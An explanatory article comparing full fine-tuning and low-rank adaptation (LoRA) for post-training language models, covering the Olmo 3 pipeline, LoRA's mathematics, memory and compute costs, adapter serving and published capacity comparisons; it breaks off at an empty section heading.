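# Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation for alignment, and how to document the training method

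## Fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation and released checkpoints

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has billions of numbers called weights, most of which are arranged in large matrices. Fine-tuning changes these matrices so that the model behaves differently, such as by following instructions, reasoning at greater length or declining to help with a crime. Developers mostly use either full fine-tuning, which allows every weight to change, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them.

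LoRA spread because it uses less memory and computation than full fine-tuning. The two methods can also produce models that differ in what they learn, what they forget and how their safety training turns out, so the choice matters to users as well as to whoever pays for the hardware. Someone who downloads a finished model depends on the documentation to learn which method the developer used, and the documentation may not mention it.

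### From pretraining to release

Olmo 3 7B Think is a good model to follow from start to finish because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published the training data and the weights after each step. The "7B" means roughly seven billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Two shorter runs follow. Midtraining uses 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question answering, and a long-context extension uses 50 billion tokens that include many long documents. The result is Olmo 3 Base, which continues a text competently but has had no dedicated training as an assistant, although Ai2 deliberately included some instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining.

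Three further steps, known as post-training, turn this into the Think model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with example answers, here with the reasoning written out at length. This makes each token of the example answer more probable given the text before it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Its success depends on the gap in quality between the two answers. When Ai2 updated its preference data for a sister model, Olmo 3 Instruct, with answers from uniformly strong models, the results were no better than with the older data, but they improved once the team picked worse answers for the rejected side.

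The last step is reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score usually comes from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences. Olmo 3 was trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on another model with an RLVR stage, explains that the method is attractive in practice because developers don't need a separate reward model, whose noise could obscure the training signal. Ai2 uses the term RLVR a little loosely, because its RL data also include general chat, where a program can't verify whether an answer is good.

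| Stage | Starts from | Data | Objective | Saved as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension | Untrained weights | Dolma 3 | Predict the next token | Olmo-3-1025-7B |
| SFT | Olmo-3-1025-7B | Dolci-Think-SFT-7B | Reproduce example answers | Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT |
| DPO | Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT | Dolci-Think-DPO-7B | Favour preferred answers over rejected ones | Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO |
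| RLVR | Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO | Dolci-Think-RL-7B | Earn a higher score | Olmo-3-7B-Think |

Each entry in the last column is a checkpoint, which is one saved set of weights. Checkpoints from the same family can behave quite differently. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think*, the document that describes the model and accompanies the download, has scores for all three post-training checkpoints. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the model scores 77.9 after SFT, 75.9 after DPO and 88.2 after RL. On OMEGA, a mathematics test, its score falls at each step, from 45.0 to 40.5 to 37.8.

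A training stage takes a model from one checkpoint to the next. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose, defines a stage in its guidance as any "identifiable step that constitutes a substantive change to the model" (reproduced in *What Carries Forward?*, 2026), which leaves room for argument over what is substantive. A more workable definition is one continuous run with its own data, objective and settings. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the training of a small OLMo 2 model in close to this way, listing a starting checkpoint, dataset, objective and optimizer for each run. Its RLVR training has two runs, the second starting from the checkpoint the first produced, so this definition counts them as two stages even though both are called RLVR.

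Developers also choose the order of the stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence as Olmo 3. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports on a family of models from Swiss public institutions that were trained with reinforcement learning before DPO. The 8B model, but not the 70B, then had a final stage of training on a published charter of values.

People often use "base model" for the product of pretraining, but for any given stage the base model is the checkpoint from which that stage starts. Ai2 uses the term in this second sense in the machine-readable headers of its model cards. The header for the final Think model lists the DPO checkpoint as the base model, and the header of *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think DPO* lists the SFT checkpoint. The starting checkpoint is not always the obvious one. Ai2 began the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct from the Think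 SFT checkpoint because that raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 checkpoints from seven model families. In that comparison, the right parent for the SFT version of InternLM2-7B was internlm2-base-7b rather than the separately released internlm2-7b, which had gone through additional pretraining.

### Two ways to update a matrix

Full fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and may adjust any of them at every step. It changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ can be any matrix of the same shape. Fine-tuning a model with 175 billion weights therefore produces a separate set of 175 billion changes for each task.

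Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suspected that the change did not need so much freedom. Earlier research had shown that pretrained language models could still learn new tasks when training could move them only within a small random subspace of their weights. The team, at Microsoft, guessed that the change to each matrix would be similarly simple, and wrote it as the product of two thin matrices:

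$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than either $d$ or $k$. Training never touches $W$; in the jargon, $W$ is frozen. Only $A$ and $B$ learn, and together they form the adapter. (Hu and colleagues keep the word "adapter" for an older technique that inserts extra layers into the network, which can confuse anyone who goes back to the original paper.)

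$A$ starts with random numbers and $B$ with zeros. Their product is therefore zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like its base model. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix $W'$, which full fine-tuning would use, then the gradient for $B$ is $\frac{\alpha}{r}GA^T$ and the gradient for $A$ is $\frac{\alpha}{r}B^TG$. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would change. Because $A$ starts random, the first step changes $B$ alone, and $A$ starts to change once $B$ is no longer zero.

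The rank $r$ sets how many independent directions the update can use. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ terms, each of which maps one direction in the input to one direction in the output. In Olmo 3 7B, each weight matrix in the attention layers is 4,096 by 4,096, so it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ hold 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter has 131,072, or 0.8% of the matrix's count. At rank 1 it would have 8,192, and at rank 2,048 it would be as large as the matrix it modifies.

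The scaling factor $\alpha/r$ controls the strength of the adapter's contribution. Hu and colleagues kept $\alpha$ fixed at the first rank they tried, because changing it has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum of $r$ terms into an average, so a higher rank does not by itself make the first step bigger. In the experiments for *LoRA Without Regret*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, the early learning curves for different ranks were so similar that the researchers feared a bug was stopping the rank setting from taking effect.

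The matrices that get an adapter are called the target modules. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has an attention part, with query, key, value and output matrices, and a feed-forward part known as the MLP, which usually holds most of the weights. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. Thinking Machines got better results with adapters on every layer. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, adapted only the MLP, at rank 1, in most of their experiments. Describing a method only as "LoRA" therefore leaves out the target modules and the rank, which both affect the adapter's size. On all layers of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, the adapter has 0.70 billion numbers at rank 256 and about three million at rank 1.

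Two common variants are QLoRA and rank-stabilised LoRA. QLoRA, which Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses the frozen weights to four bits and trains the adapter at higher precision. Rank-stabilised LoRA divides the adapter's update by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$, so that the scaling does not limit high-rank adapters.

### Merging

A developer can publish an adapter as a small separate file, for use with the base model, or can merge it. Merging means computing $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once for every adapted matrix and saving the result. The merged matrix has the same shape as $W$, so the model runs exactly as fast as before, and anyone who still has the adapter can subtract it again and recover the original. (Developers also speak of merging when they average the weights of several checkpoints, as Ai2 did after running midtraining twice for the 32B version of Olmo 3. That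 is a different operation.)

A merged checkpoint has the same set of weight matrices and the same file size as a fully fine-tuned one, and it doesn't store $A$ and $B$ separately. Someone who also has the base model can subtract its weights from the merged ones and examine the difference, but the merged file alone doesn't allow this comparison.

### Singular values and singular vectors

The usual tool for examining such a difference is the singular value decomposition. Multiplying by a matrix turns one list of numbers, the input, into another, the output. However complicated the matrix, one can always write it as a sum of simple pieces:

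$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots$$

Each piece takes the part of the input along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the strength $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along the direction $u_i$. The directions are the singular vectors, and the strengths are the singular values, conventionally listed from largest to smallest. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. A matrix that triples the first coordinate and divides the second by ten has singular values 3 and 0.1, and for many purposes one could ignore the second.

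The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix therefore produces a change with at most 16 nonzero singular values, although rounding during a merge can add tiny extra ones. Full fine-tuning can produce a change with 4,096. Rank alone can be misleading, because a full update may have thousands of nonzero singular values but carry most of its strength in a few dozen.

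### What "alignment" stands for

Alignment generally means getting an AI system to behave as its developers and users intend. No experiment measures this directly. Studies that compare update methods instead test whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether it starts to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, or whether it follows instructions. A model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another. Ettinger and colleagues found that between the SFT checkpoint and the final checkpoint of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, instruction following on IFEval rose from 81.7 to 85.6, while the safety score fell from 89.5 to 87.6.

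Refusal is an attractive measure because it is easy to score, but it is a narrow proxy for the rest of alignment. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained models on harmful requests paired with refusals, asked them 310 policy-violating questions, and had another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judge whether the responses were safe. They did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying. A model could score perfectly on this test and still comply with a disguised request, deceive its user, or refuse harmless questions. Xu and colleagues test for refusal of harmless questions, called over-refusal, separately from safety.

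### Objective and update method

SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning are objectives: they define what training rewards. Full fine-tuning and LoRA are update methods: they define which numbers training may change, and in what form. Hu and colleagues make the separation visible by writing the SFT objective twice. For full fine-tuning it is

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

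where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the example answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $\Phi$ all the weights of the model. For LoRA it is

$$\max_{\Theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi_0+\Delta\Phi(\Theta)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\Phi_0$ is the frozen base model and $\Theta$ the much smaller set of numbers in the adapter. Both expressions add up the same quantity, the log-probability of the example answers. Only the variables have changed. One could put the DPO loss or an RL reward in place of the log-probability and the same substitution would go through, which is why the team could call LoRA "agnostic to training objective". Thinking Machines ran the comparison under two objectives, with SFT on instruction and reasoning datasets and with RL on mathematics problems, using both update methods each time.

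"SFT" in a model's description does not specify whether training changed all the weights or only an adapter, and "LoRA" does not specify what the model was trained to do. If each of three post-training stages could have used either method, the description "SFT, DPO, RLVR" fits eight different training histories. Ai2 gives the dataset and objective of all three stages in its card for Olmo 3 Think, but does not state whether any stage changed all the weights or trained an adapter.

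A downloader doesn't always need to know whether a checkpoint was trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA, set up well, matched full fine-tuning in RL and on small to medium SFT datasets. But two methods that match on the training task can differ on others. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained the same reasoning models on the same refusal data with the same SFT objective, both methods made the models comparably safe, but full fine-tuning reduced their reasoning ability noticeably more. A downloader who knows only the objective can expect refusals from either checkpoint, but would also need to know the update method to judge whether the model's mathematics is likely to have suffered.

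## What each method costs in memory, computation and storage

LoRA saves a lot of memory and a moderate amount of arithmetic, but it sometimes saves no time. For a model with 8 billion weights, a typical adapter cuts the memory for the weights and the values that training stores alongside them from about 128 GB to about 17 GB, but it cuts the arithmetic by only a third. Which of these savings matters depends on the developer's hardware and on how many versions of the model they want.

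### Memory during training

An 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 GB if each weight is stored in 16 bits (two bytes). Training needs much more memory because the computer keeps several other numbers for every weight it changes. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into memory, gives the usual count. It assumes mixed precision, in which the GPU does most of its arithmetic in 16 bits but updates a more precise 32-bit "master" copy of the weights. It also assumes the popular optimizer Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square.

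| In memory | Bytes per weight | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | QLoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 2 (QLoRA: about 0.5) | none | 16 GB | 4.1 GB |
| Trained weights | 2 | 16 GB | 0.08 GB | 0.08 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 16 GB | 0.08 GB | 0.08 GB |
| Master copy | 4 | 32 GB | 0.17 GB | 0.17 GB |
| Average gradient | 4 | 32 GB | 0.17 GB | 0.17 GB |
| Average squared gradient | 4 | 32 GB | 0.17 GB | 0.17 GB |
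| Total | | 128 GB | 16.7 GB | 4.8 GB |

The adapter in the table covers all seven matrices in each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which comes to about 42 million weights. Each of those takes the full 16 bytes. The saving comes from the 8 billion frozen weights, which take only two bytes each because they need no gradient, master copy or averages. The ratio is similar for bigger models. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 needs 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning and 142 GB with a rank-16 adapter. With 80 GB GPUs, full fine-tuning would therefore need 14 and the adapter two.

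Sixteen bytes per weight is a convention, and other training recipes give different totals. Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA reduced the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. Those figures imply about seven bytes per weight for full fine-tuning and a saving of about two thirds, compared with seven eighths under the sixteen-byte convention.

The totals also leave out activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass produces and the backward pass needs, which can take more memory than everything else. In an example from *ZeRO*, training a model with 1.5 billion weights on batches of 32 sequences, each about a thousand tokens long, takes 24 GB for the items in the table and about 60 GB for activations. Gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them later, reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation. LoRA still needs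 activations, because the gradient for $A$ depends on the input to each adapted matrix, and the error signal has to pass back through the frozen layers to reach adapters in earlier layers.

Measured memory is therefore well above the 16.7 GB in the table. *Nonlinearity as Rank* (2026) reports a peak of 31.7 GB for a rank-8 adapter on Llama 3 8B, about twice the size of the model's 16-bit weights. Raising the rank to 32 added less than 0.4 GB, so lowering the rank saves little memory. *SOS-LoRA* (2026) describes an attempt to fully fine-tune the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on two 48 GB GPUs, which needed a modified recipe to avoid running out of memory. At 16 bytes per weight, the model needs 112 GB before activations, more than the GPUs' combined 96 GB.

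### Storing the frozen weights in four bits

With LoRA, the frozen weights account for nearly all of the table's total. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) shrinks them by rounding. It divides each matrix into blocks of 64 weights, rescales each block by its largest value, and rounds every weight to one of 16 levels, so each weight takes four bits. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so the method spaces the levels to match, with more of them near zero.

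Each block also has to store its scale. A 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, and compressing the scales reduces this to 0.127 bits. Eight billion weights then take about 4.1 GB. In practice the saving is somewhat smaller. Dettmers and colleagues measured 5,048 MB for a 7-billion-weight model, for which the same calculation gives 3.6 GB. The adapter's weights took only 26 MB, so they had enough memory to put adapters on every layer. They also reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, so they could do it on one GPU.

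QLoRA stores the model's weights in four bits, but the GPU converts them back to 16 bits before each multiplication, so QLoRA does all of LoRA's arithmetic plus the conversion. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for HAR* (2025), which trained small transformers to recognise human activities from sensor data, found that LoRA was generally faster than QLoRA for this reason.

### Where the two-thirds figure comes from

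Thinking Machines calculate that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. The derivation takes a single token and a single matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. If $x$ is the input to the matrix, $y$ its output, and a bar marks the gradient of the loss with respect to a quantity, full fine-tuning carries out three operations:

$$y = Wx \qquad\quad \bar{x} = W^T\bar{y} \qquad\quad \bar{W} = \bar{y}x^T$$

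Training the weight matrix $W$ takes three operations. The first is the forward pass, the second sends the error signal to the layer below, and the third calculates how to change $W$. Each takes $N^2$ multiply-adds, one for every weight, so the total is $3N^2$.

LoRA never changes $W$ and can skip the third operation. It does have to carry out all three for $A$ and for $B$. At rank $R$ each of these has $NR$ weights, which adds $3NR$ multiply-adds for each matrix. The ratio of LoRA's arithmetic to that of full fine-tuning is

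$$\frac{2N^2 + 6NR}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2R}{N}$$

With $N = 4096$, LoRA does 0.67 times as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 0.79 times as much at rank 256. The two are equal at about rank 683, and LoRA does more at higher ranks.

LoRA saves much less computation than memory. Of the 16 bytes per weight in full fine-tuning, 14 are needed only to change the weight, and LoRA leaves almost all the weights unchanged. But LoRA still needs two of the three multiplications, because every token has to go forward through the whole model and the error signal has to come back.

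The derivation omits the part of attention that compares tokens with one another. That part involves no weights, so it takes the same computation in both methods, and on long texts it brings the ratio closer to 1. Gradient checkpointing also raises the ratio. If it repeats the entire forward pass, it adds $N^2$ to both totals, and the ratio at low rank becomes three quarters.

A per-token calculation also leaves out how many tokens each method needs. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a 0.6-billion-weight model learned a reasoning task in stages of increasing length. A rank-8 adapter took 1.56 times as many steps as full fine-tuning to finish the same stage, so its total computation was 95% of full fine-tuning's. A rank-64 adapter took 1.13 times as many steps and used 85% of the computation. Each setting was run only once, so these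 ratios are rough, but most of the theoretical saving was lost at rank 8 and more than half at rank 64.

### Training time

GPU time depends on moving numbers in and out of memory as well as on multiplying them. An adapter does little arithmetic, but in a standard implementation it repeatedly reads and writes the large arrays of activations. When Zhu and colleagues added an adapter to a frozen 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the forward pass slowed by about 40% and the backward pass by about 36%, and the slowdown was nearly the same at rank 16 and rank 32. Much of this slowdown comes from the software. Their own code, which combines several memory operations, ran 1.27 times as fast as the standard version on average.

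On small models, the overhead can outweigh the saving. In *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, Ko (2025) timed three models of 0.3 to 1.5 billion weights on an A100 GPU. LoRA's combined forward and backward passes were slower in every case, by 11% to 47%. LoRA does better on the largest models. On GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues processed 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full fine-tuning, so LoRA took about a quarter less time per token.

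Training times differ most when memory runs short. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) used a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Adapters of rank 16, 96 and 256 trained in 59, 61 and 73 minutes, while full fine-tuning took 384 minutes. Rank 812 took 364 minutes, although it trained only 39% as many weights as full fine-tuning. The difference in computation can't explain a sixfold gap in time. At the highest ranks, the card was so short of memory that training had to use smaller batches and recompute activations.

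The rank-8 run in *Nonlinearity as Rank* took 11.6 hours on about 110,000 coding examples. In a much smaller job, *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trained rank-1 adapters for the 8-billion-weight Qwen3. Training each adapter on 270 question-answer pairs took 42.3 seconds and cost about 2.4 cents, assuming $2 an hour for an H100 GPU. Generating the training data cost about $120, as much as training 5,000 of the adapters.

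### Storage and serving

A fully fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model is a 16 GB file. The rank-16 adapter is 84 MB, about 190 times smaller. A company that wants a separate version for each of 1,000 customers would need 16 TB for full copies, or 100 GB for one base model and 1,000 adapters.

A server can also run all the adapters from one copy of the base model. Since $(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx$, leaving out the scaling factor, it can compute $Wx$ for many customers' requests in one batch and then add each customer's own $BAx$. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that works this way. It keeps all the adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those the current batch needs. Computing the $BAx$ terms adds very little work, and the gain from batching $Wx$, which takes most of the computation, is far larger.

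A model with its adapter merged in needs no extra computation per token, but each merged copy occupies 16 GB and can serve only one version, so requests for different versions can't share a batch. Hu and colleagues suggested keeping a single copy and switching versions by subtracting one adapter and adding another, which saves memory but still serves one version at a time. Merging makes sense for a model with a lot of traffic, and separate adapters for many versions with little traffic each.

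Separate adapters also limit how much computation a server can reuse. Servers normally save the intermediate results for text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions. Results computed under one adapter are generally wrong for another, so each version of the model needs its own saved results.

The speedup from shared serving is hard to determine. Sheng and colleagues reported up to four times the throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program, but they ran vLLM with merged copies. In *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, Kliukovkin (2026) reviewed 62 such systems and found that "vLLM" referred to at least five different setups in the 27 papers that used it for comparison. The reported gains ranged from a few percent to 57.9 times and can't be ranked. These systems are promoted for serving large collections of adapters, but the median main test used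 only 20.

### Searching for settings and data

Training a good model usually takes more computation than a single run, because developers seldom get the settings right the first time. LoRA has more settings than full fine-tuning, since developers choose the rank, the scaling factor and the target modules as well as the learning rate and batch size. *A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search* (2026) counts more than 45,000 combinations of commonly used values, without varying the target modules. Developers also can't directly reuse the learning rate from full fine-tuning, because the best one for LoRA is around ten times higher.

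For *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) planned 1,008 runs at the AI company Baseten. They found that one LoRA learning rate, 0.001, was close to the best for models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. If that holds on other data, a developer can skip much of the search for good training settings. In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that batch size also matters, changing accuracy on a mathematics test by more than ten percentage points. The best batch size was about the same for small and large models and for low and high ranks, so they recommend finding it with a small model and a low rank.

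*A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization* reduces search time by up to ten times by training on a subset of the data, a popular shortcut. However, larger datasets allow larger batches, so a search on a subset could select a batch size that is needlessly small for the full run.

Choosing the data mixture requires its own search, because each candidate, such as one with a different share of refusals in safety training, needs another run and evaluation. Five mixtures, four learning rates and three random seeds make 60 runs, or nearly 700 hours at 11.6 hours each. With LoRA, several candidates can train on one GPU with a shared frozen base model, as *ALTO* (2026) describes. By the count in the table, ten adapters and one base model need 23 GB before activations, while ten full fine-tuning runs need 1,280 GB. Sharing the base does not reduce computation in the same way, because each candidate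 still has to pass its own data through it.

### When the saving decides the choice

For someone with a single GPU, memory usually determines which method to use. Standard full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model doesn't fit on an 80 GB card, while LoRA fits comfortably and QLoRA can run on much cheaper hardware. A business that serves hundreds of versions of one model has almost as little choice, because keeping a full copy of each one loaded would be too expensive.

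A laboratory with a large cluster can choose more freely between the two methods. *ZeRO* calculates that the 120 GB for a 7.5-billion-weight model falls to 1.88 GB per GPU when split across 64 GPUs. If the laboratory plans to release one merged checkpoint, LoRA also saves nothing in storage or serving. LoRA then saves at most a third of the arithmetic, and a modest difference in what the model learns or forgets could easily matter more. The model in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs* was small enough for memory not to matter, and the researchers used full fine-tuning for all their other experiments because it needed similar computation and did not require choosing a rank.

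## How much each method can learn

For most post-training, a LoRA adapter can learn as much as full fine-tuning if it has enough weights for the data, covers the right matrices and trains at a suitable learning rate. It falls behind when a model continues pretraining on billions of tokens of new text. LoRA also did worse in many published comparisons where the adapter had more than enough weights, but at least some of those gaps come from the settings used.

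### Code and mathematics

The belief that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning owes a lot to *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a careful comparison by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on code and mathematics with both methods, using up to 20 billion tokens of raw text (either Python code or web pages containing mathematics) for continued pretraining and much smaller sets of questions and answers for instruction tuning. They put adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on every layer and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

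The coding test, HumanEval, measures how often the model writes a Python function that passes a set of checks. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems.

| Training data | Tokens | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 20 billion | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages | up to 20 billion | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions and answers | 73 million per pass | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
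| Mathematics questions and answers | 103 million per pass | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

LoRA clearly underperformed full fine-tuning in continued pretraining, and the gap grew with more data. After 20 billion tokens of code, the rank-256 adapter performed about as well as full fine-tuning had after 4 billion. The adapter caught up on the instruction data, but slowly in mathematics. It took eight passes over the data to reach its best math score, while full fine-tuning scored slightly higher after two.

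The ranks that people more often use did worse on code. After four passes through the programming questions, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%. In mathematics, rank 64 reached 62.4%, perhaps because word problems in English are closer to what Llama 2 saw in pretraining. On Tülu-v2-mix, a general mixture of conversations and other instruction data, even low ranks matched full fine-tuning. The paper's title is therefore more sweeping than its results. (The other half of the title, about forgetting, is also in dispute: *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) attributes that result to comparing the methods at only one learning rate each.)

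### When the adapter runs out of room

Thinking Machines tested many more ranks, from 1 to 512, on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. For every condition, the team tried a range of learning rates and kept the best. In the main runs, the models trained for one pass through Tulu3, an instruction dataset, or through part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of long reasoning examples.

The team measured log loss instead of scoring finished answers. Log loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to each token of the example answers. It is much less noisy than a benchmark score, so small differences between ranks show up clearly. But two models with the same average loss can still differ in skill, such as how often their programs run.

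High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had almost the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, then kept improving but more slowly, and this slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. On a 1-billion-weight model the curves matched less closely, and high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other.

Biderman and colleagues found that a rank-256 adapter did much better with a large scaling factor, $\alpha = 512$, than with $\alpha = 32$, whatever the learning rate. Thinking Machines used $\alpha = 32$ at every rank and could not improve on it. It isn't clear why the two teams' results differ.

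Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap between the two methods was small at a batch size of 32 and shrank as training went on, but it persisted at larger batch sizes. Raising the rank did not help. The likely cause is that LoRA trains a product of two matrices instead of the weight matrix itself. Both methods did best with small batches, so the gap matters mostly to developers who want large batches to use many GPUs efficiently.

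### Which matrices to adapt

Many later projects followed Hu and colleagues in adapting only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines found that this performed worse than adapting only the MLP matrices, even with a similar number of trainable weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-128 MLP adapter with 0.24 billion weights did better than a rank-256 attention adapter with 0.25 billion. Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones brought no further gain. The team saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning and in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. Biderman and colleagues also found that most of the benefit on code came from adapting the MLP.

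Thinking Machines suggest an explanation based on gradients. Early in fine-tuning, how much training on one token changes the prediction of another depends on how well their gradients line up, measured by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. The MLP layers have most of the weights, so they contribute most to that sum. An adapter that covers them therefore starts out learning in nearly the same way as full fine-tuning, while an attention-only adapter leaves out most of the sum.

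### Counting bits

A rough calculation can predict when an adapter will run out of room. If the data contain about one bit of information per token and each trained weight can hold about two bits, then an adapter with $P$ weights has room for $T$ tokens as long as

$$T < 2P$$

The figure of one bit per token comes from the log loss. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a loss of one bit on that token, and language models average roughly one bit per token on typical data. The total loss over a first pass through a dataset is the length of a compressed copy of the dataset, so this number of bits is enough to memorise it. The figure of two bits per weight comes from experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on synthetic facts containing a known amount of information.

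On Llama 2 7B, an adapter on every layer has about 2.5 million weights for each unit of rank, so it can store about 80 million bits at rank 16 and about 1.3 billion at rank 256. The 20 billion tokens that Biderman and colleagues used for continued pretraining would need about 16 times the capacity of their largest adapter, and LoRA fell behind there, as expected. But their 73 million tokens of programming questions should just fit at rank 16 and easily at rank 64, and both ranks still did much worse than full fine-tuning.

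One bit per token is an upper bound on what the model has to store, because it covers every arbitrary choice of wording, and a model can learn to program without memorising those. This makes the calculation too pessimistic about LoRA. But it is too optimistic in assuming that an adapter attached to a frozen model can hold two bits per weight, the maximum that Allen-Zhu and Li reached after long training. The calculation also leaves out how fast an adapter learns. Thinking Machines regard how much capacity real supervised data require as an open question.

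Baseten (2025) found a similar limit in a clinical note-writing task. Adapters of rank 1 and 4 kept up with full fine-tuning on smaller datasets but fell behind at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above still matched it. At about 1,000 output tokens each, those examples contain roughly 30 million bits, enough to fill a rank-6 adapter on a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B. The calculation is rough, so its close agreement with the results is partly luck. Other data may need far less capacity, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught refusals with rank-1 adapters.

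### What the theory guarantees

*Look Within or Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the solutions available to LoRA and similar methods are a strict subset of those available to full fine-tuning. For LoRA, this follows directly from the limit on rank. The best full fine-tuning solution must therefore fit the training data at least as well as the best LoRA solution. The proof doesn't establish which solution training will find, or how well that solution will work on new examples.

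The 2025 version of the paper, *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, also argues that full fine-tuning gains more from each additional example. With $N$ examples, the error from having limited data is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/N}$ for full fine-tuning and $\sqrt{k/N}$ for LoRA, where $d$ and $k$ are the numbers of weights each method trains. The upper bound for full fine-tuning falls faster as $N$ grows only because it starts much higher, and this doesn't imply that the error itself falls faster. The experiments are better evidence. On Llama 2 7B, LoRA generally did better with fewer than 20 examples per class, and full fine-tuning did better with more.

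The team also compared the two methods on GSM8K with an adapter of rank 8. The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 30.0% with full fine-tuning and 22.9% with the adapter, and the 13-billion-weight version scored 47.0% and 35.9%. The 70-billion-weight model scored 62.0% and 61.0%, but it had scored 58% before any fine-tuning, so neither method added much.

Limited adapter capacity is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems. Even at 300 tokens each, they contain a little over 2 million bits, and a rank-8 adapter on just the query and value matrices of the 7B model could hold about 8 million. Instead, the adapter may have been on the wrong matrices, or the learning rate may have suited full fine-tuning better. In *How Much is Too Much?*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA at particular ranks was competitive with full fine-tuning on reasoning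 tasks, and sometimes better.

### The tenfold learning rate

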